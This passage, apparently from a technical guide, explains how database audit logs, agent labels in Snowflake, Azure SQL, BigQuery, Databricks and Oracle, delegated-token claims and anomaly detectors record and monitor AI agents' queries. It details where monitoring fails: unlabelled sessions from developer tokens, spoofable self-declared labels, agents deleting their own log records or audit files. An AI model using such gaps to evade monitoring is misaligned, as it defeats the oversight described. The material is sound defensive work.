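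In SQL Server, an audit on a table may miss queries that reach it through a view. When the same owner has both the view and the table, SQL Server checks the user's permission on the view but not on the table, as Kelley demonstrates. An administrator who audits `SELECT` on `employees` should therefore query the `office_headcount` view on a test server and check which object names appear in the log. If `employees` isn't among them, the policy should cover the view too. The same test is worth running with pgAudit.

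### What an object-level record can miss or overstate

Snowflake's documentation page *ACCESS_HISTORY view* lists several kinds of access that the view doesn't log. Failed queries appear only in `QUERY_HISTORY`, so an agent's attempt to read a forbidden table isn't in the access record. The view also omits uses of `RESULT_SCAN`, which fetches the results of an earlier query. If the agent retrieved the York result again an hour later, the view would show only the original read. For views built on other views, Snowflake records the view named in the query and the base table but not the views in between, which makes it harder to find the one that exposed the column.

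Copies need a separate search. If the agent saves the salaries in a new table, that table becomes the base object for later queries, so a search for `EMPLOYEES` finds the query that made the copy but not later reads of it. Snowflake's column lineage, stored in `objects_modified`, links each copied column to its source. An investigator can use it to list the copies and then search for reads of each one.

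The record can also include columns that don't appear in the query. A join written with `USING` may add such columns to `direct_objects_accessed`, and Snowflake suggests using `ON` instead. The record shows which columns a query used, but not whether it returned any rows. If the agent had misspelled York, `SALARY` would presumably still be in the record, even though the result would be empty.

Some programs, such as Snowflake's Python connector, can send several statements in one request and get back a single query ID. If an MCP server logs only this ID, which belongs to the parent query, an investigator must search for it in the `parent_query_id` column of `ACCESS_HISTORY` to find the individual statements. Other engines, such as Spark, can read certain Snowflake tables without running SQL in Snowflake. According to Snowflake's *Horizon Iceberg REST Catalog operations in ACCESS_HISTORY*,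 the view records these operations only when they succeed, and typically under a service account.

### What audit logs usually lack

None of these products records the values a query returned. Azure SQL stores the number of rows, and pgAudit does too if an administrator turns on `pgaudit.log_rows`. The York record would therefore show one row but not the salary in it. Rerunning the query returns today's data, which may differ if the employee has had a raise or a second person has joined the office.

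Audit logs can also omit the values sent to the database. By default, pgAudit replaces parameters with `<not logged>`. If it audited the program that read 50,000 customers with the id as a parameter, it would write 50,000 entries, and none would include the id. Turning on `pgaudit.log_parameter` beforehand makes pgAudit record the values. Quest, which sells database tools, gives a similar example from SQL Server. A user changed an address type's name to "Office #4", but the audited `UPDATE` contained `@Name` instead of the new value.

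The audit log also lacks the reason for the query, unless the client adds it. SQL Server lets a program write its own text to the log through the procedure `sp_audit_write`. An MCP server could use this to store a task number, but the number would be only as reliable as the program that supplied it.

Audit logs record only the activity their policy covers, and some exclusions are built in. SQL Server doesn't audit temporary tables, for performance reasons. If an agent copies `employees` into a temporary table, the audit can record the read of the original, but later queries on the copy may appear only as batch text, possibly without the right object name.

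### Volume and personal data

The size of an audit log depends mostly on whose queries it covers. At 1 KB a record, an agent that answers 1,000 questions a day with about 13 queries each, the average that Liu and colleagues measured, would add 13 MB a day. An order-processing program that runs 300 lookups a second would add nearly 26 million records a day, or about 26 GB. Auditing everything the agent does therefore takes little storage if it has its own login. If it shares the order program's service account, the company must record both programs' queries or find some other way to separate them.

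pgAudit's documentation warns of an "enormous volume of logging" under some settings. For bulk inserts, the log may be many times larger than the data itself, because it stores everything as text. Recording each table separately adds to this, since a query that joins four tables produces four entries, each with the full SQL text unless `pgaudit.log_statement_once` is on. Logging can also make queries noticeably slower. For Azure servers with many busy databases, Microsoft recommends auditing each database separately and considering whether the log needs every completed batch. Snowflake doesn't charge extra for the account-level access history but does charge for the version that combines all of an organisation's accounts.

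Some ways of reducing log volume remove evidence about agents in particular. pgAudit can skip statements that read only PostgreSQL's system catalog, where the database keeps its schema. This option reduces noise from administration tools, which query the catalog often. But agents also query the catalog when they explore a database, so with this option the log might begin at the first read of business data.

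Audit logs also accumulate personal data. In one of pgAudit's sample entries, the logged `UPDATE` includes the new contents of a `password` column. A query that filters by a patient's name and diagnosis would put both in the log, where people without access to the patient table could see them. Setting `pgaudit.log_statement` to off removes the SQL and keeps the object names, which protects patients' privacy but also removes the details an investigator would need to identify the people affected. Restricting who can read the log keeps those details. In SQL Server, a company can also record who has read the audit files by auditing uses of `fn_get_audit_file`, the function that reads them.

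### Keeping the log out of reach

Audit records are not reliable evidence of what an account did if that account can change them. Microsoft warns that members of SQL Server's `sysadmin` role can tamper with any part of an audit, and that members of `db_owner` can tamper with the audit specifications in their database. According to its documentation, pgAudit can't reliably audit superusers. Even without bad intent, an agent told to free disk space might delete old audit files because they are large and seem unused.

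An agent's login should therefore have none of these privileges, and the records should go to storage that neither the agent nor the database's administrators control. If the records must stay in files on the server, Microsoft recommends restricting the folder to the SQL Server service account, the audit administrators and the people who read the log. A login with the `CONTROL SERVER` permission can still reach the files through the database engine. The Windows Application log is a poor audit target because any authenticated user can write to it.

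Append-only storage accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. Azure SQL writes its audit logs to append blobs, a type of cloud file that grows only at the end. Somebody with enough access could still delete the whole file, so a company can add an immutability policy, which blocks deletion for a set period. The policy must allow "protected append writes", or the database couldn't keep adding records. Microsoft requires the immutability period to be shorter than the audit log's retention setting. If logs are kept for 365 days and locked for 300, for example, an administrator could delete a file during its last 65 days.

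Signed storage makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. At regular intervals, a program outside the database computes a hash of each new log file and signs it with a private key. If anyone later alters a single character, the file no longer matches its signed hash. Each signed entry can also include the hash of the previous one, so that removing a whole file breaks the chain of hashes. The database's administrators must not be able to use the key, or they could alter a file and sign it again.

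Both methods protect only the records that reach them. If Azure SQL skips an event under heavy load, the stored file will be intact and correctly signed but will not contain that event.

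## How a query is labelled as an agent's

An audit log can be complete and safe from tampering without showing that an agent sent a query. To show this, the log needs an agent label, which is a recorded field, tag or comment that identifies the statement as issued by an agent. The database platform sets some labels when software logs in. The agent, or the program around it, supplies others as text about itself.

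### Three ways to log in

Microsoft lists three ways for its SQL MCP Server to log in to a database: a username and password, a managed identity, or on-behalf-of access. Suppose the warehouse manager asks the assistant to count late orders and later runs the same count in a desktop query tool. The table below shows the audit record for each kind of login and for the manager's own query. The values are invented, but the fields come from Microsoft's *SQL Database audit log format*.

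| Field | Agent, password | Agent, managed identity | Agent, on-behalf-of access | Manager's own query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `server_principal_name` | `assistant-svc` | `sql-mcp-prod` | `m.evans@example.com` | `m.evans@example.com` |
| `obo_middle_tier_app_id` | Empty | Empty | `5d0c71e2-...` | Empty |
| `application_name` | `mcp-server` | `mcp-server` | `mcp-server` | `query-tool` |
| `client_ip` | 10.0.4.12 | 10.0.4.12 | 10.0.4.12 | 10.0.9.77 |
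| `statement` | `SELECT COUNT(*)...` | `SELECT COUNT(*)...` | `SELECT COUNT(*)...` | `SELECT COUNT(*)...` |

When an agent logs in to the database with a password or a managed identity, its queries are all recorded under one name, which doesn't show which user asked the question. If only the agent uses that login, the name is a good label, because an investigator can find all the agent's queries with one filter. A managed identity is slightly better evidence that a query came from the agent, because it has no password that someone could copy into another program.

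With on-behalf-of access, by contrast, the log shows the manager's name for both the agent's query and the manager's own, so a search by user returns both. The application name and network address differ in this example, but the client sets the application name, and the address helps only if people and agents connect from different machines. Only the `obo_middle_tier_app_id` field records, from the login itself, that an application connected for the manager.

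Microsoft added this field in October 2023, at first only for Azure SQL Database, according to *SQL Auditing support for OBO access request from middle tier applications* (Saluru, 2023). An administrator can look up the application's name from its ID with a PowerShell command.

The application ID in the audit record identifies the MCP server, which may serve more than agents. The program behind Microsoft's server can also offer the same data to websites through REST and GraphQL, two common ways for web pages to request data. If the manager opens a web page that fetches orders through REST, the audit record would probably contain the same application ID as the agent's query. In Microsoft's own test of on-behalf-of access, a web page calls the REST address and the database returns the name of the user it identifies, with no language model involved. A company that wants the ID to indicate an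 agent should therefore run a separate server for MCP, with its own application ID. Even then, two agents that use the same server would have the same ID.

Microsoft also has a newer arrangement, described in *Agent OAuth flows*, in which each agent uses its own identity, rather than a shared application's, to exchange the user's token for a new one. If the agent then connects directly to Azure SQL, the field should contain the agent's ID. If an MCP server in between exchanges the token again, the field would presumably contain the server's ID instead.

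Microsoft's server won't start with both response caching and on-behalf-of access turned on, so when on-behalf-of access is on, the cache can't keep repeated questions out of the log.

Running an agent's queries under the user's identity can also let the agent read more than its task requires. Saluru notes that roles stay with the user and never pass to the application, so an agent working for a manager has the manager's permissions. If the manager may read the `salaries` table, so may the agent, even when it is only counting late orders. An agent with its own login could have access to the order tables alone, and an attempt to read salaries would then fail and leave a record. Some companies may have to choose between knowing which user the agent served and limiting what it can read.

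### Snowflake's agent-active sessions

In 2026, Snowflake introduced a scheme that records the user and whether an agent is active separately. The scheme marks a session as agent-active based on how the client connected and logged in. Snowflake's *Agent identity* distinguishes autonomous agents, which have their own identity and privileges, from delegated agents, which act for a user.

For an autonomous agent, an administrator creates a user of type `SERVICE_AGENT`. Snowflake's *SERVICE_AGENT user type* (2026) announced that this type became generally available in July. Every session this user opens is agent-active, whether the user logs in with a key, a token or an identity from a cloud platform.

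A delegated agent uses a person's session, so the user type can't identify it. Many such agents connect through OAuth, a standard that lets people authorise an application to act for them without giving it their password. Snowflake stores each application's settings in an integration. If an administrator sets `IS_AGENTIC = TRUE` on the integration, Snowflake marks sessions that come through it as an agent's. An application can also exchange the user's credential for a delegated token whose actor type is `agent`. Snowflake's own agents and the MCP server it runs for customers need no setting.

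Snowflake marks a query as an agent's in two places. One is the `agent_type` column in the query history, which Snowflake began to roll out on 27 July 2026, according to *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views* (2026). Its value is `CORTEX_AGENT` for one of Snowflake's own named agents, `CORTEX_LITE_AGENT` for a temporary one, or `EXTERNAL_AGENT` for another company's. The value describes only the agent that directly invoked the query.

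`ACCESS_HISTORY`, which also finds the tables beneath a view, has the `agents_info` column. This contains a list of all the agents involved, from the nearest to the query to the one at the top. Suppose the manager asks an outside assistant about late orders, and it passes the question to a Cortex agent, which runs the SQL. The column should then look like this (the names are invented):

```json
[
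  {"agentType": "CORTEX_AGENT", "agentId": "4471",
   "agentName": "LOGISTICS.PUBLIC.ORDERS_AGENT"},
  {"agentType": "EXTERNAL_AGENT", "agentId": null, "agentName": null}
]
```

The query history would show `CORTEX_AGENT` for this query, so an investigator who searched it for `EXTERNAL_AGENT` would miss the outside assistant's part.

The second entry has no ID or name because Snowflake leaves both empty for external agents. If the manager uses two external agents, the column doesn't show which one was involved. An autonomous agent is easier to identify because it has its own username. For a delegated agent, Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view* describes an `authn_event_id` column that links each query to the login that authorised it. The login record may help to tell the two external agents apart.

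The two views don't cover the same queries. A query can take up to 45 minutes to appear in the query history and up to three hours in the access history. Because the access history omits failed queries, these have an `agent_type` but no `agents_info`. A search that combines the views therefore needs a left join, which keeps queries that have no match in the second view:

```sql
SELECT q.start_time, q.user_name, q.execution_status,
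       q.agent_type, a.agents_info, q.query_text
FROM snowflake.account_usage.query_history AS q
LEFT JOIN snowflake.account_usage.access_history AS a
  ON a.query_id = q.query_id
WHERE q.agent_type IS NOT NULL
  AND q.start_time >= DATEADD('day', -7, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP());
```

Older monitoring scripts may rely on the `invoker_identity` column instead. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view (Account Usage): invoker_identity column replaced by agents_info* describes a pending update that will remove this column, so those scripts will need changing.

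### What NULL means in Snowflake

According to Snowflake's documentation, `agent_type` is `NULL` if no agent invoked the query. A safer reading of `NULL` is that Snowflake did not recognise an agent.

The clearest gap involves programmatic access tokens, which are strings that a program can use in place of a password. Suppose a developer creates a token for their own account and pastes it into the settings of an MCP server on their laptop. The agent's queries now run under the developer's name. Snowflake says it doesn't treat a session as agentic when the token is the only sign, so the `agent_type` is `NULL`, as it would be if the developer had typed the SQL. If a `SERVICE_AGENT` user logged in with the same kind of token, Snowflake would mark the session as agentic because of the user type.

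An agent's queries can also go unlabelled if it uses an ordinary service account or an OAuth integration that nobody has flagged. Queries from before the July rollout probably have no label either. A `NULL` label doesn't show that a person sent the query, because queries from conventional programs have one too.

Snowflake's documentation of *IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED* counts connections through its managed MCP server as external agents, but the definition of `EXTERNAL_AGENT` in the query history doesn't mention them. An administrator can check how these queries are labelled by sending one through the server and looking at its row in the query history. Short queries that use only hybrid tables, which Snowflake designed for fast lookups and updates, may have no row.

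A missing label can change what an agent can read, as well as what the log shows. Companies can write masking policies that hide a column whenever the function `IS_AGENT_ACTIVATED` returns true. They can also limit an agent's privileges, since a delegated agent otherwise inherits all its user's privileges, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*. If an administrator sets the limit through a session policy, Snowflake ignores it when no agent is active. The developer's unmarked agent would therefore see the hidden column and have the developer's full privileges, while its queries looked like the developer's own. An application can keep the limit in force by attaching it to a delegated token, where it applies whether or not Snowflake has detected an agent.

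Snowflake can also label a query as an agent's when no agent wrote it, because the label is based on the login, and an administrator's settings determine which logins count as an agent's. If a sales dashboard and an assistant share one OAuth integration, setting `IS_AGENTIC` marks the dashboard's fixed queries as an agent's. If somebody steals the key of a `SERVICE_AGENT` user and types SQL by hand, Snowflake will label every statement `EXTERNAL_AGENT`.

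### BigQuery and Databricks

BigQuery's label depends on the tool an agent uses. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* says that both SQL tools on BigQuery's MCP server automatically attach `goog-mcp-server: true` to the job, which is BigQuery's term for a unit of work such as running a query. An investigator can search for it in the `JOBS` view:

```sql
SELECT creation_time, user_email, query
FROM `region-eu`.INFORMATION_SCHEMA.JOBS, UNNEST(labels) AS l
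WHERE l.key = 'goog-mcp-server' AND l.value = 'true';
```

The model can't leave this label out, because Google's server adds it. But queries that an agent sends through the ordinary BigQuery programming library, or through another company's MCP server, don't have the label. The automatic label is also the same for every agent. The client can add its own labels, and a company could use one to record the agent's name.

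The server has separate tools for listing tables and reading their definitions, so much of an agent's exploration may not appear among the labelled SQL. For fast queries, the server may also return no job ID, because BigQuery creates no persistent background job. An agent's lookups are often fast, so they may be missing from `JOBS`. An administrator should send a short test query through the server and check that it appears there with its label.

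Databricks labels the queries of Genie, its tool for answering questions in ordinary language. In *Genie One*, a post on Databricks' community forum, devyani_k asked how to see what users had asked Genie and which SQL it had run in response. A Databricks employee replied that the query history contains the SQL and that the field `query_source.genie_space_id` identifies the queries that came from Genie. A space is a Genie workspace set up for certain data, so the field can distinguish queries from a logistics space from those from a payroll space.

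However, the system tables don't contain the question, and the employee knew of no documented link from a question to the SQL it produced. To link the two, the employee recommended using Genie's API, which returns the question and the generated query together, and logging both. This works only for applications the company controls, and only from the day it starts logging. An outside agent that queries a Databricks SQL warehouse has no Genie space, so an empty Genie space field doesn't show whether another agent sent the query.

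### Oracle and the agent that gives the wrong name

Oracle's SQLcl MCP server produces more labels than any of these products, but some of them depend on the model describing itself correctly. Oracle says the server puts the name of the MCP client, such as Claude, in the `MODULE` column of `V$SESSION` and the name of the model in `ACTION`. Each query that a model generates also includes a comment, as in this example from Oracle:

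```sql
select /* LLM in use is Claude Sonnet 4 */ * from employees
```

The model's name also goes into the server's log table, `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG`.

Customers noticed that these labels could be wrong, and Smith says they often ask why the server reports one model when they know they are using another. He explains that Oracle instructs the agent to identify itself when it writes code, but an agent sometimes misunderstands the instruction or treats it as an example or a suggestion. It could then leave the name out or copy a sample name. Smith adds that some agents follow the instruction very well, and that Oracle planned to make it clearer.

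Smith's account is credible evidence that the problem exists, since he manages the product and has little reason to invent a fault in it, but he gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The design of the tool also fits his explanation. Smith (2026) shows that the tool for running SQL has an optional argument named `model` that defaults to `UNKNOWN-LLM`. The server therefore relies on the agent to identify the model, and records the default if the agent enters nothing.

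A search by model name could miss some of that model's queries and include another model's. This matters if, for example, a company learns that one version of a model tends to delete rows by mistake and wants to review everything that version did. The host application's settings or the model provider's bills would be better evidence of which model was running. `UNKNOWN-LLM` is still useful because it shows that the statement came through the MCP server.

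The client name in `MODULE` should be more dependable, since the model doesn't have to write it. But any Oracle application can set that column, so it isn't proof of an agent either. It has a practical advantage over the log table because Oracle's sampled session history also stores `MODULE` and `ACTION`, out of reach of an ordinary login.

The log table is more exposed. In Oracle's example, the query has no schema name before the table, which suggests that the table is in the schema of the user the server connects as. Oracle users can normally change the tables in their own schema, so an agent that can run any SQL could delete the record of its own queries. If the server connects as several users, each probably has a separate log, and an investigator has to find them all. Oracle also advises administrators to prune the table regularly and suggests a limit of 1,000 records. At 13 queries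 per question, the average in the Berkeley experiment, that would cover fewer than 80 questions.

Another kind of Oracle agent runs inside the database, and its records don't depend on a name the model supplies for itself. Oracle's *DBMS_CLOUD_AI_AGENT History Views* lists columns for the task that called each tool, the tool's input and output, and the start and end times. Most database records lack the task name. Users can see only the history of tools they own and can't give others access. Even a database administrator sees only the objects they own, so a security team may need each agent owner's help.

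### Platform labels and declared labels

How far an investigator can trust a label depends on who supplies it. Snowflake works out `agent_type` from the login, and Azure SQL takes the middle-tier application's ID from the login token. An agent can't change either value by writing different text. To avoid these labels, it would have to connect another way, such as with a developer's saved token.

The model name in Oracle's `ACTION` column, a comment that an agent writes into its SQL, and an application name that a client chooses are all self-reported. An honest agent may get these wrong, as Smith found, and an intruder can copy them. For example, an intruder who adds `/* LLM in use is Claude Sonnet 4 */` to a query could make it look like the assistant's routine work.

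A label that ordinary code adds falls between the two. Google's server adds its label to every SQL call, and a company could program its own MCP server to add one too. The model has no part in adding the label, but the label is only as trustworthy as the server's code and credentials. Another program with the same credentials may be able to write the same value.

Declared labels are still worth collecting because they are often the only source for details such as the model and the task, and most agents have no reason to give false ones. Labels that don't match other evidence are also worth investigating, such as when a statement carries an assistant's comment but comes from a login that the assistant never uses.

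### The `act` claim in delegated tokens

The most direct way to record both a person and an agent is to name both in the credential. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, South (2025) argues that agents too often impersonate their users. When they do, the service receives a credential that names only the user, so its logs can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. South instead recommends delegation, in which the access token identifies both.

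An access token is a short signed document, and the statements in it are called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the user, and the `act` claim, short for actor, identifies whoever is acting for them. To get such a token, the agent sends the identity provider two others, one for the user and one for itself. The result has the form shown in WSO2's *Token exchange for agents*, a guide from a maker of identity software. With the names filled in, it might contain:

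```json
{
  "sub": "m.evans",
  "act": { "sub": "orders-assistant" }
}
```

If the assistant hands the work to a second agent, the claims can nest. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft from the body that sets many internet standards, describes how a token can show that one agent delegated to another, which delegated to a third. The outermost `act` identifies the current agent, and earlier ones sit inside it:

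```json
{
  "sub": "m.evans",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sql-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orders-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The order runs from the nearest agent to the first, as in Snowflake's `agents_info`. The identity provider signs the token, so neither agent can alter the names without invalidating the signature. That makes the claim much stronger evidence than a comment in the SQL.

The database may never record the names of the user and the agent. If an MCP server accepts a delegated token but then logs in to the database with a shared password, the database receives neither name. Even a database that accepts delegated tokens may log only part of what they contain. Snowflake recognises a token with an agent as the actor, but records only the type `EXTERNAL_AGENT`, without a name or ID. Azure SQL's audit log has a field for one middle-tier application but none for a chain of agents. An investigator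 may therefore need the identity provider's log to learn which agent asked for the token.

Products also differ in how they write these claims. McGuinness, in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed standard, points out that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across token types or classify the type of actor. An `act` claim might identify an agent, a conventional program or a human assistant. McGuinness proposes a `sub_profile` field to record which. Until products share a standard like this, a company that uses several of them will have to translate each one's claims before comparing logs. South would also add the agent's model and version to its identity. If the identity provider supplied those values, an investigator wouldn't have to rely on the model to identify itself.

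### Trace identifiers in SQL

None of these labels identifies the request that led to a query, unless each task gets its own token. Tracing systems, which software engineers already use to follow requests, give each request a random identifier when it begins. Each program that handles the request records the identifier and passes it on. If the host, the MCP server and the database all record the same identifier, an investigator can match a statement to one tool call even when hundreds of tasks share a login.

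Databases have no standard field for such an identifier, so the client has to put it somewhere else. One option is a comment in the SQL:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_at > promised_at
/*traceparent='00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01'*/
```

The 32-character part identifies the whole request, and the 16-character part identifies one step within it. The final `01` means the sender may have kept a record of the trace. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save space, so an identifier that ends in `00` may not match any stored trace.

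OpenTelemetry is the open-source project whose standards most tracing tools follow. Under its 2025 conventions for database clients, tracing libraries may add a comment like this at the end of a statement, but should do so only if a user turns the feature on. An organisation that already traces its applications may therefore not have the identifiers in its SQL.

The position of the comment determines which records keep it. Query Store would drop the identifier above because it comes after the statement. Azure SQL's audit log and PostgreSQL's live view would also cut it off in a long query, because they limit the length of the text. `pg_stat_statements` could show at most one identifier for thousands of executions, whereas PostgreSQL's server log would keep every identifier.

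Putting the comment after the word `SELECT`, as in Oracle's example, avoids most of the truncation and gets the comment into Query Store. But if each statement has a different identifier, Query Store treats every execution as a new query, so it would skip most of them under `AUTO` and fill up under `ALL`. SQL Server also looks up cached plans by query text, so a unique comment in any position makes it compile the same query each time. A fixed comment, such as the agent's name, avoids these problems but can't identify individual requests.

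Storing the identifier in a session field keeps it out of the SQL. The identifier above, from `00` to `01`, has 55 characters, so it fits in SQL Server's `context_info`. It would also fit in PostgreSQL's `application_name`, which normally holds up to 63 characters. Snowflake's query history stores the value of the `QUERY_TAG` session parameter with each statement for a year. BigQuery's custom labels could serve the same purpose. SQL Server's field is less durable because it appears in the live view of sessions but not in the audit log, although an event trace can collect it with each statement.

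Session fields are risky with connection pools because a field keeps its value until a program changes it or the pool resets it. If the MCP server sets an identifier for the manager's question and doesn't replace it before handling a colleague's question, the database will record the colleague's queries under the manager's request. This is worse than having no identifier because the record looks correct. A comment can't carry over because it belongs to one statement.

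The MCP server's code should add the identifier in either case. If the model had to copy a 55-character string into each query, it might change a digit or reuse an old string. The investigator would then be relying on another declared label.

### Comparing the labels

| Label | Who sets it | Access paths it covers | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login used only by one agent | Administrator creates it; database records it | Every connection with that login | The agent may have used another login |
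| `obo_middle_tier_app_id` in Azure SQL | Microsoft's platform, from the login token | On-behalf-of access through any application, agentic or not | The user connected directly, or software used a password or managed identity |
| `agent_type` and `agents_info` in Snowflake | Snowflake, from the login and the administrator's settings | Snowflake's own agents, `SERVICE_AGENT` users, flagged OAuth integrations, delegated tokens with an agent as actor | A person, a conventional program or an unrecognised agent; for `agents_info`, perhaps a failed query |
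| `goog-mcp-server` in BigQuery | Google's MCP server | Its two SQL tools | The query came another way, possibly from an agent using a programming library |
| `genie_space_id` in Databricks | Databricks | Queries from Genie | The query didn't come from Genie, but another agent may have sent it |
| `MODULE` in Oracle | SQLcl MCP server, with the client's name | Sessions through that server | Another route, or a program that changed the value |
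| `ACTION` and SQL comment in Oracle | The agent declares the model; the server fills in `ACTION` | Sessions and model-written queries through the SQLcl MCP server | Another route, or an agent that ignored the instruction |
| `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG` in Oracle | SQLcl MCP server | Tool calls through that server | Another route, routine pruning, or deletion by the agent's own login |
| `act` claim | Identity provider | Programs that accept delegated tokens | The agent impersonated the user, or a program on the way used its own login |
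| Trace identifier | Tracing library or MCP server | Only programs where somebody turned it on | Usually that nobody turned it on, or that the record cut it off |

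## How anomalous queries are detected

Labels and logs narrow the search, but someone still has to find the few statements worth investigating among what may be millions. Detection methods range from a rule an administrator can write in a few minutes to language models trained on past SQL. Each method reduces records to features (the properties it compares), computes a score and raises an alert when the score passes a limit. The simplest methods often work best for monitoring agents, because the others depend on regular behavior, which agents may not show.

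### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks each record against a condition that a person has written. In the earlier examples, company policy forbids agents to read `customers` directly, and an assistant that only answers questions has no reason to change data. One query on SQL Server's audit log can check for both:

```sql
SELECT event_time, object_name, statement
FROM sys.fn_get_audit_file('E:\Audit\*.sqlaudit', DEFAULT, DEFAULT)
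WHERE server_principal_name = 'assistant-svc'
  AND (object_name = 'customers' OR action_id IN ('IN', 'UP', 'DL'));
```

The rule checks the login, the object and the type of action in the audit log (`IN`, `UP` and `DL` stand for insert, update and delete). It either matches or doesn't, and every match raises an alert. It needs no training period, so it works from the agent's first day, and it doesn't depend on how the model words its SQL. It would catch the clerk's email lookup but not the unneeded lookup of a driver's phone number, which no policy forbids.

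Some actions are so far from an agent's ordinary work that a single occurrence justifies an alert. SQL Server's `xp_cmdshell` procedure, for example, runs operating system commands from SQL. *Sinister SQL Queries and How to Catch Them*, from the security monitoring vendor Splunk, includes a rule that checks Windows event 15457, which SQL Server writes when somebody changes a server setting. The rule assigns a risk score of 90 if somebody turns `xp_cmdshell` on and 60 if somebody turns it off. These scores are constants that only help an analyst decide which alert to read first, so 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack.

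Rules that search for words are less exact. The rules that McElroy and Karpovsky describe for Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring service, look for "hot words" such as `drop table`, `powershell` and `http:`. An agent that searches for customers whose website starts with `http:` would match. To reduce false alerts, the rules count the hours in the previous 14 days that contained a match. If there were more than five, they treat the word as normal for that database and raise no alert.

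The same logic applies to syntax errors, which are counted across the whole database rather than by login. If an agent sends malformed SQL in six different hours over two weeks, it switches off the syntax alert for everyone, including an intruder probing the same database. Counting by login would prevent this. The rule covers only errors 102 and 105, so an agent's wrong guesses at column names, which produce error 207, don't affect it.

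### Thresholds against a baseline

A threshold rule learns what is usual from past activity and raises an alert when a new value is far above it. One of the Sentinel detections takes Azure SQL's audit log as input and uses the number of rows each statement returned as its feature. It compares the latest hour with the preceding 14 days and computes two scores for a statement that returned *x* rows:

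- *Z* = (*x* − mean) / (standard deviation + 1)
- *Q* = (*x* − 99th percentile) / (99th percentile − median + 1)

The first score measures how far *x* is above the average, and the second how far it is above nearly all past values. Adding 1 avoids division by zero when all past values are the same. By default, the rule raises an alert only if both scores exceed 3 and *x* exceeds 500.

Suppose statements on the orders database return 40 rows on average, with a standard deviation of 120, a median of 5 and a 99th percentile of 400. If an agent exports 50,000 customers in one statement, *Z* is 49,960/121, or about 413, and *Q* is 49,600/396, or about 125, so the rule raises an alert. If the agent instead reads the same customers one at a time, as in the earlier example, *x* is 1 for every statement and the rule never raises one. A running total of rows for each login and hour would detect this.

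This baseline also covers the whole database. If a reporting program sends 2% of the statements and each returns 100,000 rows, the 99th percentile becomes 100,000, and the agent's export of 50,000 rows gets a negative *Q*. A separate baseline for each login would avoid this, unless the agent and the reporting program share a login.

McElroy and Karpovsky also provide hunting queries, which an analyst runs and adjusts by hand when searching for intruders. One measures a statement's length by splitting its text at the spaces and counting the pieces. It groups statements by login and application, then returns those whose length occurs in no more than 10% of the group's statements. This can reveal SQL injection, an attack in which someone types SQL into a web form to change the query behind it, because the added text makes the query longer.

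McElroy and Karpovsky acknowledge that the method needs predictable software, and they recommend it mainly for web applications. An agent that writes its own SQL could easily produce statements of 40 different lengths. If each length were equally common, each would account for 2.5% of the total, and the detection query would return everything the agent had sent. The method could also miss a real problem, because the lookup of a driver's phone number has nine pieces, the same number as an ordinary lookup of a customer's name and email address.

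### Learned profiles of accounts and roles

Learned profiles use many features at once. An influential example is from Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting anomalous access patterns in relational databases*, who built a profile for each role, a named set of permissions that a group of users shares. Their system turns each statement into five fields: the command, the tables and columns it returns, and the tables and columns in its conditions. They tested three levels of detail. Suppose a small database has two tables, `orders` (`order_id`, `shipped_at`, `promised_at`) and `drivers` (`driver_id`, `name`, `phone`). The phone lookup, `SELECT name, phone FROM drivers WHERE driver_id = 57`, would then look like this:

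| Field | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | select | select | select |
| Tables returned | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Columns returned | 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1] |
| Tables in conditions | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Columns in conditions | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 0, 0], [1, 0, 0] |

The coarse form only counts tables and columns. The medium form has a position for each table, and the fine form has one for each column. None of the three forms keeps the value 57.

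A naive Bayes classifier then estimates which role most probably sent the statement. For each role, it multiplies the role's share of past statements by the probability of each feature in that role's statements. It is called "naive" because it treats the features as independent of one another within each role. If the role with the highest product differs from the role the sender used, the system raises an alarm.

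Suppose the training data contain 3,000 statements from dispatchers and 2,000 from planners. Dispatchers returned `phone` in 900 statements and used `driver_id` as a condition in 1,200, while planners did neither. A plain count would give planners a probability of 0 for both features, and one zero would wipe out the whole product. Kamra and colleagues therefore blend each role's count with the frequency across all roles, as if they had added 100 average statements to the role's own. For `phone`, the overall frequency is 900/5,000, or 18%, so the planners' probability becomes (0 + 18)/(2,000 + 100), or about 0.0086. The same calculation gives 0.0114 for `driver_id`. With only these two features, the products are:

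- Dispatchers: 0.6 × 0.296 × 0.395 ≈ 0.07
- Planners: 0.4 × 0.0086 × 0.0114 ≈ 0.00004

The classifier attributes the lookup to a dispatcher. If the lookup came from an agent with the planners' role, the mismatch would raise an alarm. But if the agent serves both dispatchers and planners through one shared role, no mismatch is possible and the lookup raises no alarm.

Kamra and colleagues also tested the method on 8,368 real statements that eight applications had sent to a SQL Server database with 130 tables. They had no information on roles, so they treated each application as a role. They created anomalies by relabeling normal statements as coming from a different application. The classifier missed only 2.4–2.6% of these but raised false alarms on 17.1–19.2% of normal statements, which the researchers called a matter of concern. At the lower false-alarm rate, an agent that answers 1,000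 questions a day with 13 statements each would cause more than 2,200 false alarms daily.

When no roles exist, their system groups similar statements into clusters and assigns each user to the cluster that contains most of that user's statements. Treating the clusters as roles for the classifier worked fairly well on simulated data with one clustering method. Testing for outliers, meaning statements far from the centre of the user's cluster, missed most anomalies, probably because each anomaly was a normal statement attributed to the wrong user. The lookup of a driver's phone number could go undetected for the same reason.

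Profiles of single statements also miss gradual data theft. *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, a Purdue University thesis, observes that existing real-time methods detect when a user queries unusual tables and columns, but not when queries return more data than usual or the user accesses data more often. The thesis recommends tracking users' actions over time, since someone may steal data in several steps.

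### Language models trained on SQL

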